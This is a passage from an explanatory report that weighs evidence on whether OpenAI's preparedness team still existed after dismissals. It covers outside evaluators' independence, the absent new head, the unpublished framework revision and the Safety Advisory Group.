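Unlike members of even a separate internal team, outsiders don't depend on OpenAI's managers for their careers and can publish at least part of what they find. The agreements therefore support OpenAI's claim that it was opening its development work to more scrutiny. They also fit the critics' view that scrutiny has to be independent, and the limits on access show how much independence OpenAI was still unwilling to grant.

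### Signs of the team itself

By early December, OpenAI was not known to have named a new head of preparedness or published the revision of the Preparedness Framework that it announced on 18 August. There was also no known job advertisement or stock market filing that would show whether the team still existed. The log of changes to Astra's system card runs to 29 September and does not record a switch to new rules.

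The dismissed researchers addressed their letter to the Safety Advisory Group in October, so the committee that receives the test results apparently still existed. Korbak's account shows that OpenAI also still had a head of safety. In November the company said the outside assessments complemented its safety cases, which were the kind of work Wang had helped to lead. Safety cases might have partly replaced the framework's older reports, but OpenAI did not say so in its announcement.

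The lack of a successor fits the Financial Times' account slightly better, since a company that keeps a team usually gives it a head within four months. But one would also expect this if Jain had taken over the role herself and the rest of the team had stayed in place.
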